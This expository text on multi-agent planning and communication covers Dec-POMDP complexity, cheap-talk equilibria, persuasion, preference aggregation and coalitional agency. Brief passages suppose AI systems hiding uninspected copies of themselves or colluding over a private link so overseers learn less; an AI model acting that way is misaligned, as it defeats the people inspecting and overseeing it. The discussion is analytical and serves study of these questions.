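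### Two bits and a price

An example with a team of two shows how much messages help. Each member sees one random bit, 0 or 1, and then names a bit. The team scores 1 only if both name the exclusive-or of the two bits they saw, which is 0 if the bits are the same and 1 if they differ.

Without messages, a member's own bit is no help, because the other bit is equally likely to match it or not. Each member is therefore right half the time whatever it does. The team does best if both members are right at the same time, for example by always answering 0.

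If the first member tells the second its bit, the second knows the answer. But the first is still guessing, so the team still succeeds only half the time. With a message each way, both know the answer. Now suppose that every message costs the team c points:

| Messages | Chance that both are right | Average score after paying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One, in one direction | 1/2 | 1/2 − c |
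| One each way | 1 | 1 − 2c |

Talking pays only if 1 − 2c is more than 1/2, which means that c must be below 1/4.

A member that judges its own message in isolation could wrongly stay silent. Even if each message reduces the payoff by only 0.01, the first brings no benefit unless a second follows. If two members each wait for the other to make talking worthwhile, their payoff will stay at 1/2, although they would get 0.98 by deciding together to talk.

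The limit of 1/4 also depends on there being a penalty for every bit a member reports, whether it is 0 or 1. Goldman and Zilberstein's model has no penalty for silence, so the members could agree to send a message only when their bit is 1 and treat silence as 0. They would then send one message on average instead of two, and communicating would be worthwhile up to a penalty of 1/2 per message.

### Why it is hard to plan for separate members

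The bit game has few enough policies to check by hand, but the number grows extremely fast with the number of decisions. If a member sees one of two things before each of ten decisions, its policy must specify an action for each of 2,046 possible histories. With two actions to choose from, there are 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies, a number with more than 600 digits.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, by Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, proves that deciding whether a given team has a joint policy worth at least a given amount K is NEXP-complete for two or more members when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. This means no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

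NEXP, short for "nondeterministic exponential time", is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, even if it has no fast way to find one. Exponential time means a number of steps such as 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the problem's description. For a Dec-POMDP, the proposed solution is a joint policy, which can itself be exponentially long. "Complete" means that the problem is in the class and a computer can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it. A fast method for solving Dec-POMDPs would therefore give a fast method for solving every problem in NEXP.

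The proof uses a puzzle that mathematicians already knew to be NEXP-complete. You are given some types of tile, rules about which types may lie side by side or one above the other, and the type that must go in the top left corner. The task is to decide whether you can fill a board with n rows and n columns. If n is a billion, you can write it in ten digits, but the board has a billion billion squares.

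Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in a shorter paper with the same title, turn any such puzzle into a game for two members:

1. Chance picks two squares. The first member learns only the first square, and the second member learns only the second.
2. Each member names a type of tile for its square.
3. The team loses a point if the answers break a rule, for example by putting different tiles on the same square or a forbidden pair on neighbouring squares. Otherwise it scores 0.

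If the board has a valid tiling, both members can learn it in advance and never lose a point. Conversely, a team that is certain never to lose a point must be answering from one valid tiling, because each member's answer has to fit every square the other might have been given. So a method for working out whether the team can average 0 would also solve the puzzle. The game's description stays short because the game tracks only how the two squares are related, such as whether they are neighbours, not which squares they are.

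Messages would make the game much easier. If the two members could tell each other their squares, they would need only two tiles that fit those squares and could ignore the rest of the board. Without messages, each has to prepare for every square the other might have seen.

Mathematicians have proved that no NEXP-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. A program with exponential time can take any polynomial-time program, run it on its own text, and give the opposite answer, so no polynomial-time program can match it on every input.

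This argument doesn't use the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the refutation of that hypothesis doesn't affect the theorem about teams. Many other results about hard problems relied on the hypothesis, which concerned 3SAT, the problem of setting n variables to true or false so that a list of short conditions all hold. It said that the time needed to solve 3SAT grows at least as fast as 2^(εn) for some fixed ε above zero. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) explains that algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it by solving the problem with an exponent that grows slightly more slowly than n.

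Bernstein and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that the worst cases take more than exponential time, but this one depends on the conjecture that some problems in NEXP have no exponential-time method. Proving the conjecture would also prove that P and NP differ, which was still an open question on 3 December 2026, according to complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity.

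### What free messages change

In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) added messages to the model and proved two theorems about teams with free communication.

The first is that members can't do better than to report everything they observe. Suppose a team uses some other scheme, in which members sometimes keep quiet or lie. If they report everything instead, each member can work out which messages it would have received under the old scheme and act as it would have. The team can therefore score at least as well as before, and possibly better.

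The second theorem is that such a team has the same planning problem as a single agent. Once all members have reported, they know the same history, so we can treat the pair of observations (o₁, o₂) as one observation and the pair of actions (a₁, a₂) as one action. In the bit game, this combined agent sees both bits and gives both answers. The members can carry out any plan the combined agent could follow, with the same result.

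Judged only by its actions, such a team would look the same as one agent with several pairs of eyes and hands. It is a collective agent, and also a single optimiser, since its choices maximise one expected score. A silent team that follows its best joint policy already pursues the same score, so the goal does not come from the messages. In the bit game, the silent team does this by always answering 0. Free communication lets the team act on its pooled information, which raises its success rate in that game from 1/2 to 1.

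Planning for a single agent that can't see everything is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. To plan for one agent, a computer can follow one possible future to its end, note the result, and reuse the memory for the next. This works because the agent's best action after one history doesn't depend on what it would have done after a different one. In a team of two, the first member doesn't know which history the second has had, so its best action depends on what the second would do after each possible history.

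A problem in PSPACE can still take exponential time, and when Bernstein and colleagues published their theorem, nobody had proved that PSPACE is smaller than NEXP. They therefore described it as evidence for a possible fundamental difference between planning for one agent and planning for several.

How much messages help depends on what the members can see. Pynadath and Tambe's results were:

| What the members see | No messages, or messages at a price | Free messages |
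|---|---|---|
| Each sees the whole state | P-complete | P-complete |
| Together they see the whole state | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Together they see part of the state | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| They see nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |

P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. The robots on the grid belong in the second row, since their two positions make up the whole state. Free messages make no difference in the first and last rows, where no member knows anything that another doesn't. Similarly, in the experiments with code words, a cache helped mainly when the receiver lacked the facts in it.

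Even P-complete problems can be too large to solve, because the time needed grows with the number of states. Twenty robots on the same small grid would have 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, states.

### What a price does

Goldman and Zilberstein, like Pynadath and Tambe, found that when messages carry a penalty, the general problem is as hard as it is with no messages. The penalty could be so high that no team would ever send a message, so the general problem includes every problem in which the members stay silent. This result describes the worst case. In the bit game with a penalty of 0.01, it is easy to see that the members should talk.

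With a price, the members also have to plan when to talk. Pynadath and Tambe examined a rule used by STEAM, a system for coordinating teams. A member that sees that the team has reached its goal announces this only if

τ × C(mistake) > C(message),

where τ is the probability that some teammates haven't noticed, C(mistake) is the cost if they carry on, and C(message) is the price of telling them. If there is a 20 percent chance that a second helicopter will fly on to a target that is already destroyed, and the flight would waste 10 points, a message is worth up to 2 points.

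The rule is quick to apply, but Pynadath and Tambe found that it makes teams talk too much in many kinds of situations. Their more exact test of whether to send this one message compares every possible sequence of states and observations. With 10 states, 4 combined observations and 10 steps, there can be 40¹⁰ sequences, or about 10 quadrillion.

Members may also get most of the benefit without reporting everything. In *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2024) had each member share only a suggestion for what the whole team should do next. If a friend suggests a restaurant, you can infer that they think it is open and not too expensive. In the same way, a member can narrow down what its teammate believes by ruling out beliefs that would have led to a different suggestion.

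With three members, two actions each and three possible observations, the number of beliefs a teammate might hold can grow twelvefold at every step, reaching 248,832 after five steps. Suggesting an action for each member takes only three bits, because there are just eight combinations. In Asmar and Kochenderfer's tests, teams did about as well as under central control when the suggestions let members rule out enough of these beliefs.

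### How realistic are the assumptions?

The proof that full reporting is best assumes that the members share a common score, since a member with other aims might gain by lying. It also assumes that they have already agreed on a joint policy. Suppose two doors are equally good and the team scores only if both members use the same one. Even if both members know everything about the doors, they need a rule, such as "if in doubt, go left". They could settle it by talking, but if they make different suggestions at the same time, they need a rule about whose suggestion counts. Korsgaard's citizens had the same problem, since talking did not give them a way to decide. Identical copies of an AI system that make no random choices would at least break ties the same way if they received the same input.

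Pynadath and Tambe also assume that every message arrives correctly. In the bit game, suppose each message has probability e of arriving with the wrong bit. If the members act on what they receive, both are right with probability (1 − e)². This falls below 1/2 when e exceeds about 0.29, and the members should then ignore the messages and always answer 0. They could correct most errors by repeating each message many times, but only if the repeats are free and take no time.

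Lost messages cause a subtler problem. In the model, everyone knows that a message has arrived, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. If messages can get lost, a member that proposes the left door needs confirmation that its partner received the proposal, and the partner then needs to know that the confirmation arrived. No number of confirmations makes both members completely certain.

AI teams depart furthest from the model in how they process what they receive. Extra information can't hurt the model's ideal members, because they can ignore whatever doesn't matter. But AI teams did much better on tax problems when researchers removed irrelevant messages. The theorem also shows only that full reporting would be best, which is no reason to expect it. In the hidden-profile tasks, language models with a common goal and plenty of room to write still left out facts the others needed.

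Large teams would also have far too much to read. If each of 1,000 members reads 1,000 tokens a minute and passes them all on, every member receives 999,000 tokens a minute from the others. That would fill Qwen3-8B's configured context window in about two and a half seconds.

Each member might need to know only some of what the others know. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (2026) defines teams in which each member knows everything that the members influencing it knew. In a relay race, the second runner would have to know what the first knew, but not the other way round. This condition alone doesn't make planning easy. In the tiling game, neither member influences what the other sees, so the condition holds trivially, but the problem is still NEXP-complete.

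In the model, thinking also takes no time or effort. If all 1,000 members receive everything and work out the same best action, the team does the same thinking 1,000 times. The extra members let the team observe and do more, but they don't make it more intelligent. They could divide the thinking instead, but then each would reach conclusions the others lack, and they would again have to decide which ones to send.

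### The cost of distance

Engineers can widen a channel, but they can't make a signal travel faster than light. In glass fibre, light covers about 200,000 kilometres a second. London and Sydney are about 17,000 kilometres apart, so a message between data centres there takes at least

17,000 ÷ 200,000 = 0.085 seconds,

or 85 milliseconds, and a question and its answer take 170. Real cables follow longer routes, and equipment along the way adds more delay.

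Greater bandwidth would hardly speed up the transfer. A 6-gigabyte KV cache would take about 5 milliseconds to feed into a cable that carries 10 terabits per second. Doubling the bandwidth would cut the total transfer time from about 90 milliseconds to 87.

People on the telephone barely notice such delays. In 170 milliseconds, someone speaking at 160 words a minute says less than half a word. But a computer chip running at 3 billion cycles per second completes 510 million cycles in that time, and an AI system that writes 1,000 tokens a second could write 170 tokens. For a system that thought a thousand times as fast as a person, waiting for the answer would be like a person waiting nearly three minutes, or two days if it thought a million times as fast.

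*Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) proves that a shorter delay can never lower the best score a team can expect. This makes sense, since members with a fast link could always wait before using a message. How much a longer delay lowers the score depends on how quickly the situation changes.

Suppose the bits in the bit game can change while messages are on their way. Each member knows its own current bit and the bit the other reported, and each bit has a 30 percent chance of having changed since its owner reported it. The obvious strategy is for each member to combine its own current bit with the other's report. Both members are then right only if neither bit has changed, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, slightly worse than if they had never talked.

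The members do better if both ignore their own current bit and use the two reported bits. They then always give the same answer, and it is correct if neither bit has changed or if both have:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

A single agent that saw both current bits would always be right and would never have a reason to ignore the latest evidence. Separate members may have to ignore it to stay coordinated, even though they share a goal and their messages are free and truthful.

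A delay of 85 milliseconds doesn't matter for slow decisions, such as where to build a factory. Members in the same building could coordinate much faster, since light crosses 100 metres of fibre in half a microsecond. But when distant members have to react within a few milliseconds, each must act on what it already knows, following rules they agreed on beforehand, like the robots on the grid.

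## What if the members want different things?

The robots on the grid have no reason to mislead each other, because they share a single score. Colleagues competing for the same promotion might have a reason to, and so might AI systems that work for rival companies. When members want different things, the receiver has to consider why the sender chose that message, which limits how much the message can convey.

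### How disagreement limits a message

For example, a school might need repairs. The head teacher knows what they will cost, but the council that will pay knows only that the cost is between £0 and £60,000, with every amount equally likely. The council wants to grant exactly the cost, while the head would like £3,000 more. The head can claim any amount without penalty, and the council can't check the claim.

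If the council believed every figure, the head would add £3,000 to the true one. If the council subtracted £3,000, the head would add £6,000. Exact figures are therefore useless, but vaguer reports can work:

| The head reports | True cost | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Below £8,000 | £4,000 |
| Medium | £8,000 to £28,000 | £18,000 |
| Large | Above £28,000 | £44,000 |

Each grant is the middle of its range, which is the council's best guess. A head whose repairs cost £7,000 would like £10,000, but can no longer exaggerate slightly. Reporting "small" brings £6,000 too little and reporting "medium" brings £8,000 too much, so the head honestly reports "small".

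In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved that, under standard assumptions, the sender in every equilibrium of such a game divides the range of possible values into intervals and reveals only which one contains the truth. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that neither side could improve on by changing only its own part. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in part of the original proof, but the theorem still holds.

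To see how many reports are possible, rescale the range to run from 0 to 1. Let θ be the truth, a the receiver's action, and b the extra amount the sender wants. Here b is 3,000/60,000, or 1/20. In the standard case, the payoffs are

receiver: −(a − θ)²

sender: −(a − θ − b)².

At the boundary between two intervals, the sender must find both reports equally good. The sender's favourite action there, θ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the midpoints of the two intervals. Dean (2017) shows in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk* that this makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. In the school example, 4b is £12,000, and the intervals are £8,000, £20,000 and £32,000 long.

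If there are N intervals and the lowest has length x, their lengths add up to

N·x + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

Since x must be more than zero, N can only be as large as

2N(N − 1)b < 1

allows. With b = 1/20, the left side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the head can use at most three distinct reports. Three equally likely reports would carry just under 1.6 bits, and these three carry about 1.4 because they aren't equally likely. A cable that carried a trillion bits per second wouldn't let the head's report convey any more.

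If the head wanted £15,000 more than the cost, b would be 1/4. With even two possible reports, the upper interval would then have to be £60,000 longer than the lower one, but the whole range is only £60,000. The head therefore couldn't convey anything about the cost, and the council would grant £30,000 whatever the head said.

The limit hurts the sender too. If the head in the original example had to tell the exact truth, every grant would be £3,000 less than the head wanted. With the three vague reports, the grant typically misses the head's preferred amount by about £8,100. Both sides would prefer more informative talk, as Wolitzky (2024) explains in another lecture, *Cheap Talk*, but the head can't make an exact figure believable.

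### When honesty survives

Different interests don't always tempt members to lie. In one of Dean's examples, villagers can catch an animal only if all of them hunt. Success is worth 1 to each villager, but each has a private cost of hunting, which could be slightly more than 1. Suppose there are ten villagers, and each one's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.1. Even if everyone with a cost below 1 hunted, the chance that a villager's nine companions would all hunt is only 42 percent. Anyone with a cost above 0.42 would therefore stay home. That would make success even less likely, so more villagers would stay home, until nobody hunted.

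If each villager first announces "yes" or "no", they can agree to hunt only when everyone says "yes". A villager with a cost above 1 gains nothing by lying, since they would lose from the hunt. When each person shares this one bit, the group hunts about 39 percent of the time instead of never.

Members can also talk honestly about the parts of a decision where their interests don't conflict. Wolitzky describes a seller who wants a customer to buy either of two products. The customer shouldn't believe "both are excellent", but can believe "this one is better", because the seller doesn't care which one sells. If the value of each product and of buying nothing is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, this advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

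A receiver with two informed senders can compare their reports. The council might question the head and a builder separately and, if their reports conflicted, do something both would dislike. Neither could then gain by lying alone. Wolitzky cautions that a suitable punishment may not exist. The arrangement also fails if the head and the builder agree on a lie beforehand, so a fast private link between them could leave the council knowing less.

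Crawford and Sobel's limit applies to a single message that arrives intact. In longer conversations, some information can get through until b reaches about 0.35 (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017, *Straight Talk*). In one version, the head first says whether the cost is in the middle of the range or near one of the ends. If it is near an end, a random draw that neither side can rig decides whether the head can say which end. The risk of having to stop there makes the head willing to reveal more at the start.

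A less reliable channel can also help. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) let a random message occasionally replace the real one. When the council receives a report of a low cost, it must allow for the chance that the message is random, so it grants a little more. This is closer to what the head wanted, which makes honesty more attractive. With b = 1/10 and one message in 126 replaced, the council's average squared error falls by almost 3 percent. Noise can even make communication possible when b is between 1/4 and 1/2. When b is 1/2 or more, the head can't communicate any information, even through an impartial mediator.

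### Inspecting members and binding them

Much of the problem goes away if the sender has evidence that it can withhold but not fake. If heads can show the council their invoices, those at the schools with the highest costs will do so. The council will then assume that schools that don't show invoices have lower costs, which gives the next most expensive schools a reason to show theirs. This continues until only a school with almost no costs has nothing to gain by showing its invoices.

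AI systems could offer evidence of this kind. If two copies of a language model have the same source text, one copy can recompute the other's KV cache and check that it matches. But the check wouldn't reveal a second text that the other copy had left out. Finding a model's goals in its hidden states would be harder still, since people can't read those the way they read text.

Members may also have good reasons to hide the truth. If a seller reveals to a buyer the lowest price they would accept, the buyer can offer exactly that amount and refuse to pay more, so the seller gains nothing from the deal.

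A member whose promises others can verify might promise to tell the truth, but it might do better with a different promise. In one of Wolitzky's examples, an adviser earns £1 from selling a basic plan and £2 from selling a premium one. Half the clients need the basic plan and half need the premium one, and a client buys a plan only if at least 75 percent sure it is the right one.

- If clients can't verify anything, the adviser earns at most £1 per client on average. If they believed "you need premium", the adviser would tell everyone that.
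- If the adviser is bound to tell the truth, the average is £1.50.
- The adviser does best with a binding rule to recommend premium to everyone who needs it and to a third of those who don't. That advice is right exactly 75 percent of the time, so clients follow it, and the average is £1.67.

A binding promise makes the adviser's word worth something, but the adviser would still choose to mislead some clients.

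*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) considers a sender who publicly commits to one test but can privately run others and report only the results that help. The sender can't get the full benefit of the commitment if selective reporting could help it and the receiver is unsure enough how many private tests the sender can run. An AI system that let people inspect one copy of itself could create the same doubt if it had other copies that they couldn't see.

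The receiver can also commit in advance to a rule. Suppose the council promises to pay whatever the head asks for. The head will ask for £3,000 more than the cost, so the council will always overpay by £3,000, compared with a typical error of about £7,600 under the three vague reports. Letting the head decide therefore works better than any improvement to the channel, but the council loses control over the grant.

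### Can members merge their goals?

If inspection worked perfectly, every member would know what the others had seen and what they wanted. Pynadath and Tambe's theorem shows that the members could then act as a single agent if they shared one score. If their scores differed, they would still have to decide what the group should aim for.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, only one kind of goal is possible. His aggregation theorem makes these assumptions:

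1. Each member ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
2. The group also ranks gambles by expected utility, using a utility function of its own.
3. The members and the group all use the same probabilities.
4. If every member is indifferent between two gambles, the group is too.

The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' functions, apart from a constant that makes no difference to its choices. For two members,

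U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂.

If the group also sides with its members whenever they all prefer the same option, none of the weights has to be negative.

Suppose Ann and Ben are choosing a holiday together. Ann gives the mountains a utility of 10 and the beach 0, Ben gives the mountains 0 and the beach 10, and both give a city trip 5. A coin toss between the mountains and the beach has an expected utility of 5 for each of them, so both are indifferent between the coin toss and the city. The group must then be indifferent too. Its utility for the coin toss is the average of its utilities for the mountains and the beach, so its utility for the city must be that same average. Applying this reasoning to every gamble shows that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

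The group therefore can't prefer the city on the grounds that it treats Ann and Ben equally. Anyone who thinks the group should do so has to reject one of the assumptions.

The theorem also does not determine the weights. If you multiply all of Ann's utilities by ten, they describe the same preferences, so there is no natural scale on which to compare her numbers with Ben's. Even if Ann and Ben knew each other's minds perfectly, they would still have to bargain over how much weight each gets, or adopt a rule for deciding it.

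### When members expect different things

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies what happens when the members disagree about probabilities. Its example is a robot that will divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each gives a whole cake a utility of 30, half a cake 20 and no cake 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green.

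Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. Suppose they instead tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. By their own estimates, each now expects

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27,

so both prefer this plan.

A robot that always used the same weights couldn't offer them both 27. Whatever the colour, it would give Alice the whole cake if her share of the total weight were more than 2/3, give Bob the whole cake if her share were less than 1/3, and split the cake if her share were in between. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot could choose between splitting the cake and giving it all to the favoured owner, but the other owner would still expect no more than 20.

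Critch and Russell prove that the weights have to change with what the robot sees. They look for policies that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one owner, by that owner's own estimate, without being worse for the other. Under such a policy, the robot uses each owner's own beliefs to judge what is good for that owner, and gives the owner a weight of

starting weight × probability the owner gave to what the robot has observed.

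If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.1. Alice now has 90 percent of the total, so she gets the cake. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), an earlier version of the work, contains the same rule. When the owners have the same beliefs, their weights never change relative to each other, and the rule gives a fixed weighted sum like Harsanyi's.

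Over a series of events, the effect can be large. If two members start with equal weight, and one gives an 80 percent chance to each of five events that then happen while the other gives each 50 percent, the better forecaster ends up with 91 percent of the weight.

The arithmetic is the same as for updating beliefs on evidence, and Critch and Russell use this in their proof. They treat the robot as one agent that is unsure whether it lives in the world Alice imagines or the one Bob imagines, and whose utility depends on which world it is in. The robot can therefore still count as a single optimiser, but an observer who tracked only who got the cake would see it switch from favouring one person to favouring the other.

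The bet appeals to Alice and Bob only because they disagree. Someone who thought the two colours equally likely would expect each of them to get 15 from it, less than the 20 from splitting. Once the robot has seen the cake, the loser has a reason to break the agreement, and Critch and Russell note that such contracts depend on the parties' willingness to keep them even then.

### What pooling evidence can change

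Alice and Bob might stop disagreeing if they shared what they knew. Alice's odds on red are 9 to 1 and Bob's are 1 to 9. Suppose a witness who is right 90 percent of the time tells them both that the cake is red. The report multiplies both their odds by nine, so Alice's become 81 to 1 and Bob's become even. Bob now expects only 15 from the bet and would rather split the cake.

A second independent witness who also reported red would leave Alice 99.9 percent sure and Bob 90 percent sure. Alice's odds are always 81 times Bob's, because the same evidence multiplies both by the same factor. With plenty of evidence, that difference soon stops mattering. On a question with little evidence, such as how a new technology will change the world in fifty years, it could still lead them to opposite decisions. Pooling evidence can remove disagreements caused by having seen different things, but not those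 due to different starting assumptions. If Alice and Bob also disagreed about how reliable the witnesses were, even a long series of reports might not lead them to agree.

Each may still want to hear the witness. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) prove in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when two people start with different beliefs, each expects better evidence to move the other closer to their own view on average. Before the first witness speaks, Alice expects Bob's confidence in red to rise from 10 to about 41 percent, and Bob expects Alice's to fall from 90 to about 59 percent.

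Alice and Bob both want to eat the cake, and no evidence about the colour will change that. Two copies of a language model start from the same assumptions because they have the same weights. But if one copy's owner tells it to sell a house for as much as possible, and the other's owner tells it to buy the house cheaply, complete knowledge of the housing market won't give the copies a common goal.

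### When a group's votes contradict each other

A group that wants to act as one agent also needs beliefs that fit together, and voting doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that three engineers will launch a rocket only if it is sound and the weather will hold. They have shared all their data but interpret it differently:

| | Is the rocket sound? | Will the weather hold? | Should we launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
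| Engineer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer B | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each engineer is consistent, but each condition has a majority who believe it holds, and a majority also believes the launch shouldn't go ahead. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The engineers will launch if they vote on the two conditions and let the results decide, but not if they vote only on the launch, even though their opinions are the same either way.

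Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. They considered groups that have to judge logically connected questions like these, and asked whether a rule could meet all of the following conditions:

1. It works for any combination of consistent individual opinions.
2. It treats all members equally.
3. It settles each question only by what the members think about that question, and in the same way for every question.
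4. It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of opinions.

List and Pettit conclude that to be rational, a group must sometimes hold an opinion that most of its members reject. For example, engineers who vote separately on each condition for a launch may find that every condition passes, and so launch, even though most of them oppose launching. In List and Pettit's view, a group agent's attitudes still depend on its members' attitudes, but you can't work out the group's opinion on a question just from the members' opinions on that question. This is part of their case for treating some groups as agents in their own right.

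The choice of rule also affects whether members report their opinions honestly. If the engineers vote on the conditions, B can stop the launch by pretending to think the rocket is unsound. Even members who share all their evidence may therefore misreport their opinions when they care about the result.

### Coalitions instead of merged goals

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks a weighted sum is a poor model of how groups form. In 2025 he set out a theory of "coalitional agency", in which an agent of any size consists of smaller agents that cooperate and compete. He had introduced the idea in *Coalitional agency*. Its examples include a person who respects the wishes of their younger selves, and the United States, which began as a coalition of states and has balanced their rights against central power ever since.

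His objection to weighted sums also involves Alice, Bob and cake, but in his example two cakes are worth exactly twice as much as one. The merged agent therefore gives every cake to whichever person's utility has more weight. If the weights are equal, the agent is indifferent to who gets the cakes, and the slightest incentive could make it give them all to one person. Nothing in the merged agent protects each person's interests separately.

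The members could toss a coin to decide whose utility counts, but an agent that maximises expected utility can never prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. The loser would also have a strong reason to back out. Since the members can usually learn each other's utilities only by asking, each has a reason to lie.

Ngo therefore expects members to agree on a way of making decisions in which each member does best by acting honestly. One example is "I cut, you choose", in which the person cutting the cake has a reason to make the pieces equal. Members could also divide up the types of decision, vote, or choose one member at random for each decision. Such rules can cover situations that the members didn't foresee when they made the agreement.

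For more complicated agents, Ngo suggests combining several methods. Members would bet on what will happen, and the market prices would serve as the group's beliefs. They would bid for the right to carry out plans, and vote on what to value. Ngo sees Critch's result as support for this, because the members in that result stake their influence on their predictions. He describes the theory as vague and tentative.

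Commenters on the proposal defended the weighted sum. One pointed out that if Alice really values cakes this way, she should accept a deal that gives her slightly more than twice as many cakes half the time and none otherwise. She and Bob could build an agent that gives each cake to whichever of them is cheaper to supply. If extra cake is worth less and less to them, a weighted sum can favour sharing. For example, with Critch and Russell's numbers and equal weights, splitting the cake scores 40 and giving it all to one person scores 30.

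Ngo accepted these points but replied that the deal would break down under realistic conditions. Alice and Bob would each have a reason to exaggerate how hard it is to supply them, and either would want to leave after learning that they would get no more cake. Outsiders could also manipulate the agent, for instance by selling it pies cheaply on condition that Alice gets to eat them.

Another reader argued that two AIs planning to merge would never settle for a result that both could improve on. To reach a result that neither can improve on without hurting the other, they must maximise some weighted sum of their utilities, in some cases tossing a coin to decide which sum. This is close to what Critch and Russell prove, and the argument is strong if the AIs can verify each other's goals and make the merger irreversible. Ngo's objections matter most when they can't. *Coalitional agency* lists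 how to make such agreements binding without an outside enforcer among the problems he hopes to solve. Honeybees are an example of enforcement from within, since workers remove one another's eggs.

A third reader doubted that a coalition needs a special structure, since an ordinary agent could choose to listen to others and do what their coalition would want. In a later discussion, another reader suggested that a coalition might collapse into a single optimiser if its members chose a leader at random. Ngo replied that this would be far from the best deal available to them, and compared it to a country falling into dictatorship.

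Ngo expects coalitions and single optimisers to behave alike in the limit of perfect planning. When planning is imperfect, he thinks coalitions will describe real agents better, including AI systems well beyond human ability, because a group benefits from members who think in different terms. One part of an agent might produce a clever plan that another part can't fault in detail but, from experience, expects to fail, and a coalition lets both influence the decision. Ngo acknowledges that the theory needs much more mathematics before it can predict what kind of coalition a given set of members would form.

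## When is it right to treat a system of agents as a single optimiser?

Saying that a country wants to pollute less treats millions of people as one agent. This can be useful even though those people rarely agree about pollution. Jørgensen and colleagues test for a collective agent by comparing two models. The simpler model, which replaces the group with one rational agent, must predict what the group does and what it would do if someone changed its circumstances.

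The second condition matters because a description can fit past behaviour by accident. Suppose two bakeries have always charged the same price for bread. You could describe them as one seller with one price. But if one bakery's rent doubled and only that bakery raised its price, the description would fail.

### Comparing two models of one group

A causal game is a diagram of each agent's decisions, chance events and the scores the agents try to raise, with arrows running from causes to effects. Jørgensen and colleagues also include each agent's strategy, the rule by which it decides. The diagram can then show that a baker would adopt a new pricing rule if customers' tastes changed.

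Causal abstraction connects a detailed diagram to a simpler one through two translations. One turns detailed outcomes into simple ones, such as thousands of votes into one national pollution level. The other turns detailed changes into simple ones, such as a tax on 300 citizens into a change in what the country wants. The simple model is valid if these two procedures always give the same answer:

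1. Make the change in the detailed model, see what happens, and translate the result.
2. Translate the change, make it in the simple model, and see what happens.

If the agent in the simple model always picks the option with the highest expected utility, the group is a single optimiser as well as a collective agent. The framework also allows looser kinds of rationality, such as picking a nearly optimal option.

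Whether a group can be treated as a single agent depends only on changes to the group that can also be described as changes to that single agent. A company might therefore be one agent to an economist who studies taxes, and several agents to someone who wants to bribe an employee.

Members who share a goal can still fail the test. In one of the paper's examples, two members each choose 0 or 1. They score 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. Each member makes the best choice it can, given what the other is doing. If both are choosing 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they may keep choosing 0. A single agent choosing for both would always score 2, so the one-agent model sometimes predicts the wrong result.

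The pair passes if each member instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, because both then choose 1. The members exchange no messages in either version, so changing how they reason about each other is enough. A short conversation would probably also help.

### Ruling out empty goals

A utility function that gives every outcome the same number fits any behaviour, so even a rock would count as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore require a non-trivial agent to use different decision rules in at least two situations.

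A system can take different actions while following the same decision rule. A thermostat follows a single rule when it turns the heating on in a cold room and off in a warm one. If an engineer rewired the boiler so that "on" cooled the room, someone who wanted warmth and knew about the rewiring would reverse the rule. The thermostat would keep the old one, so it isn't a non-trivial agent.

This condition excludes systems that never adapt, but it allows systems that adapt aimlessly. For example, a bakery that changed its pricing rules for no reason whenever its suppliers changed theirs would meet the condition, with a utility function that assigns every outcome the same value.

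### A goal that neither part has

Many AI systems that learn from rewards have two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses what to do, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The critic's score depends on how accurate its predictions are, and the actor's score is whatever the critic predicts for the chosen action, so neither part optimises the reward itself.

Suppose the system controls a delivery robot that can go along a canal or over a hill. It arrives on time 30 percent of the time by the canal and 60 percent over the hill. It gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 if it is on time and 0.2 if it is late. The critic's most accurate predictions are

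canal: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

hill: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

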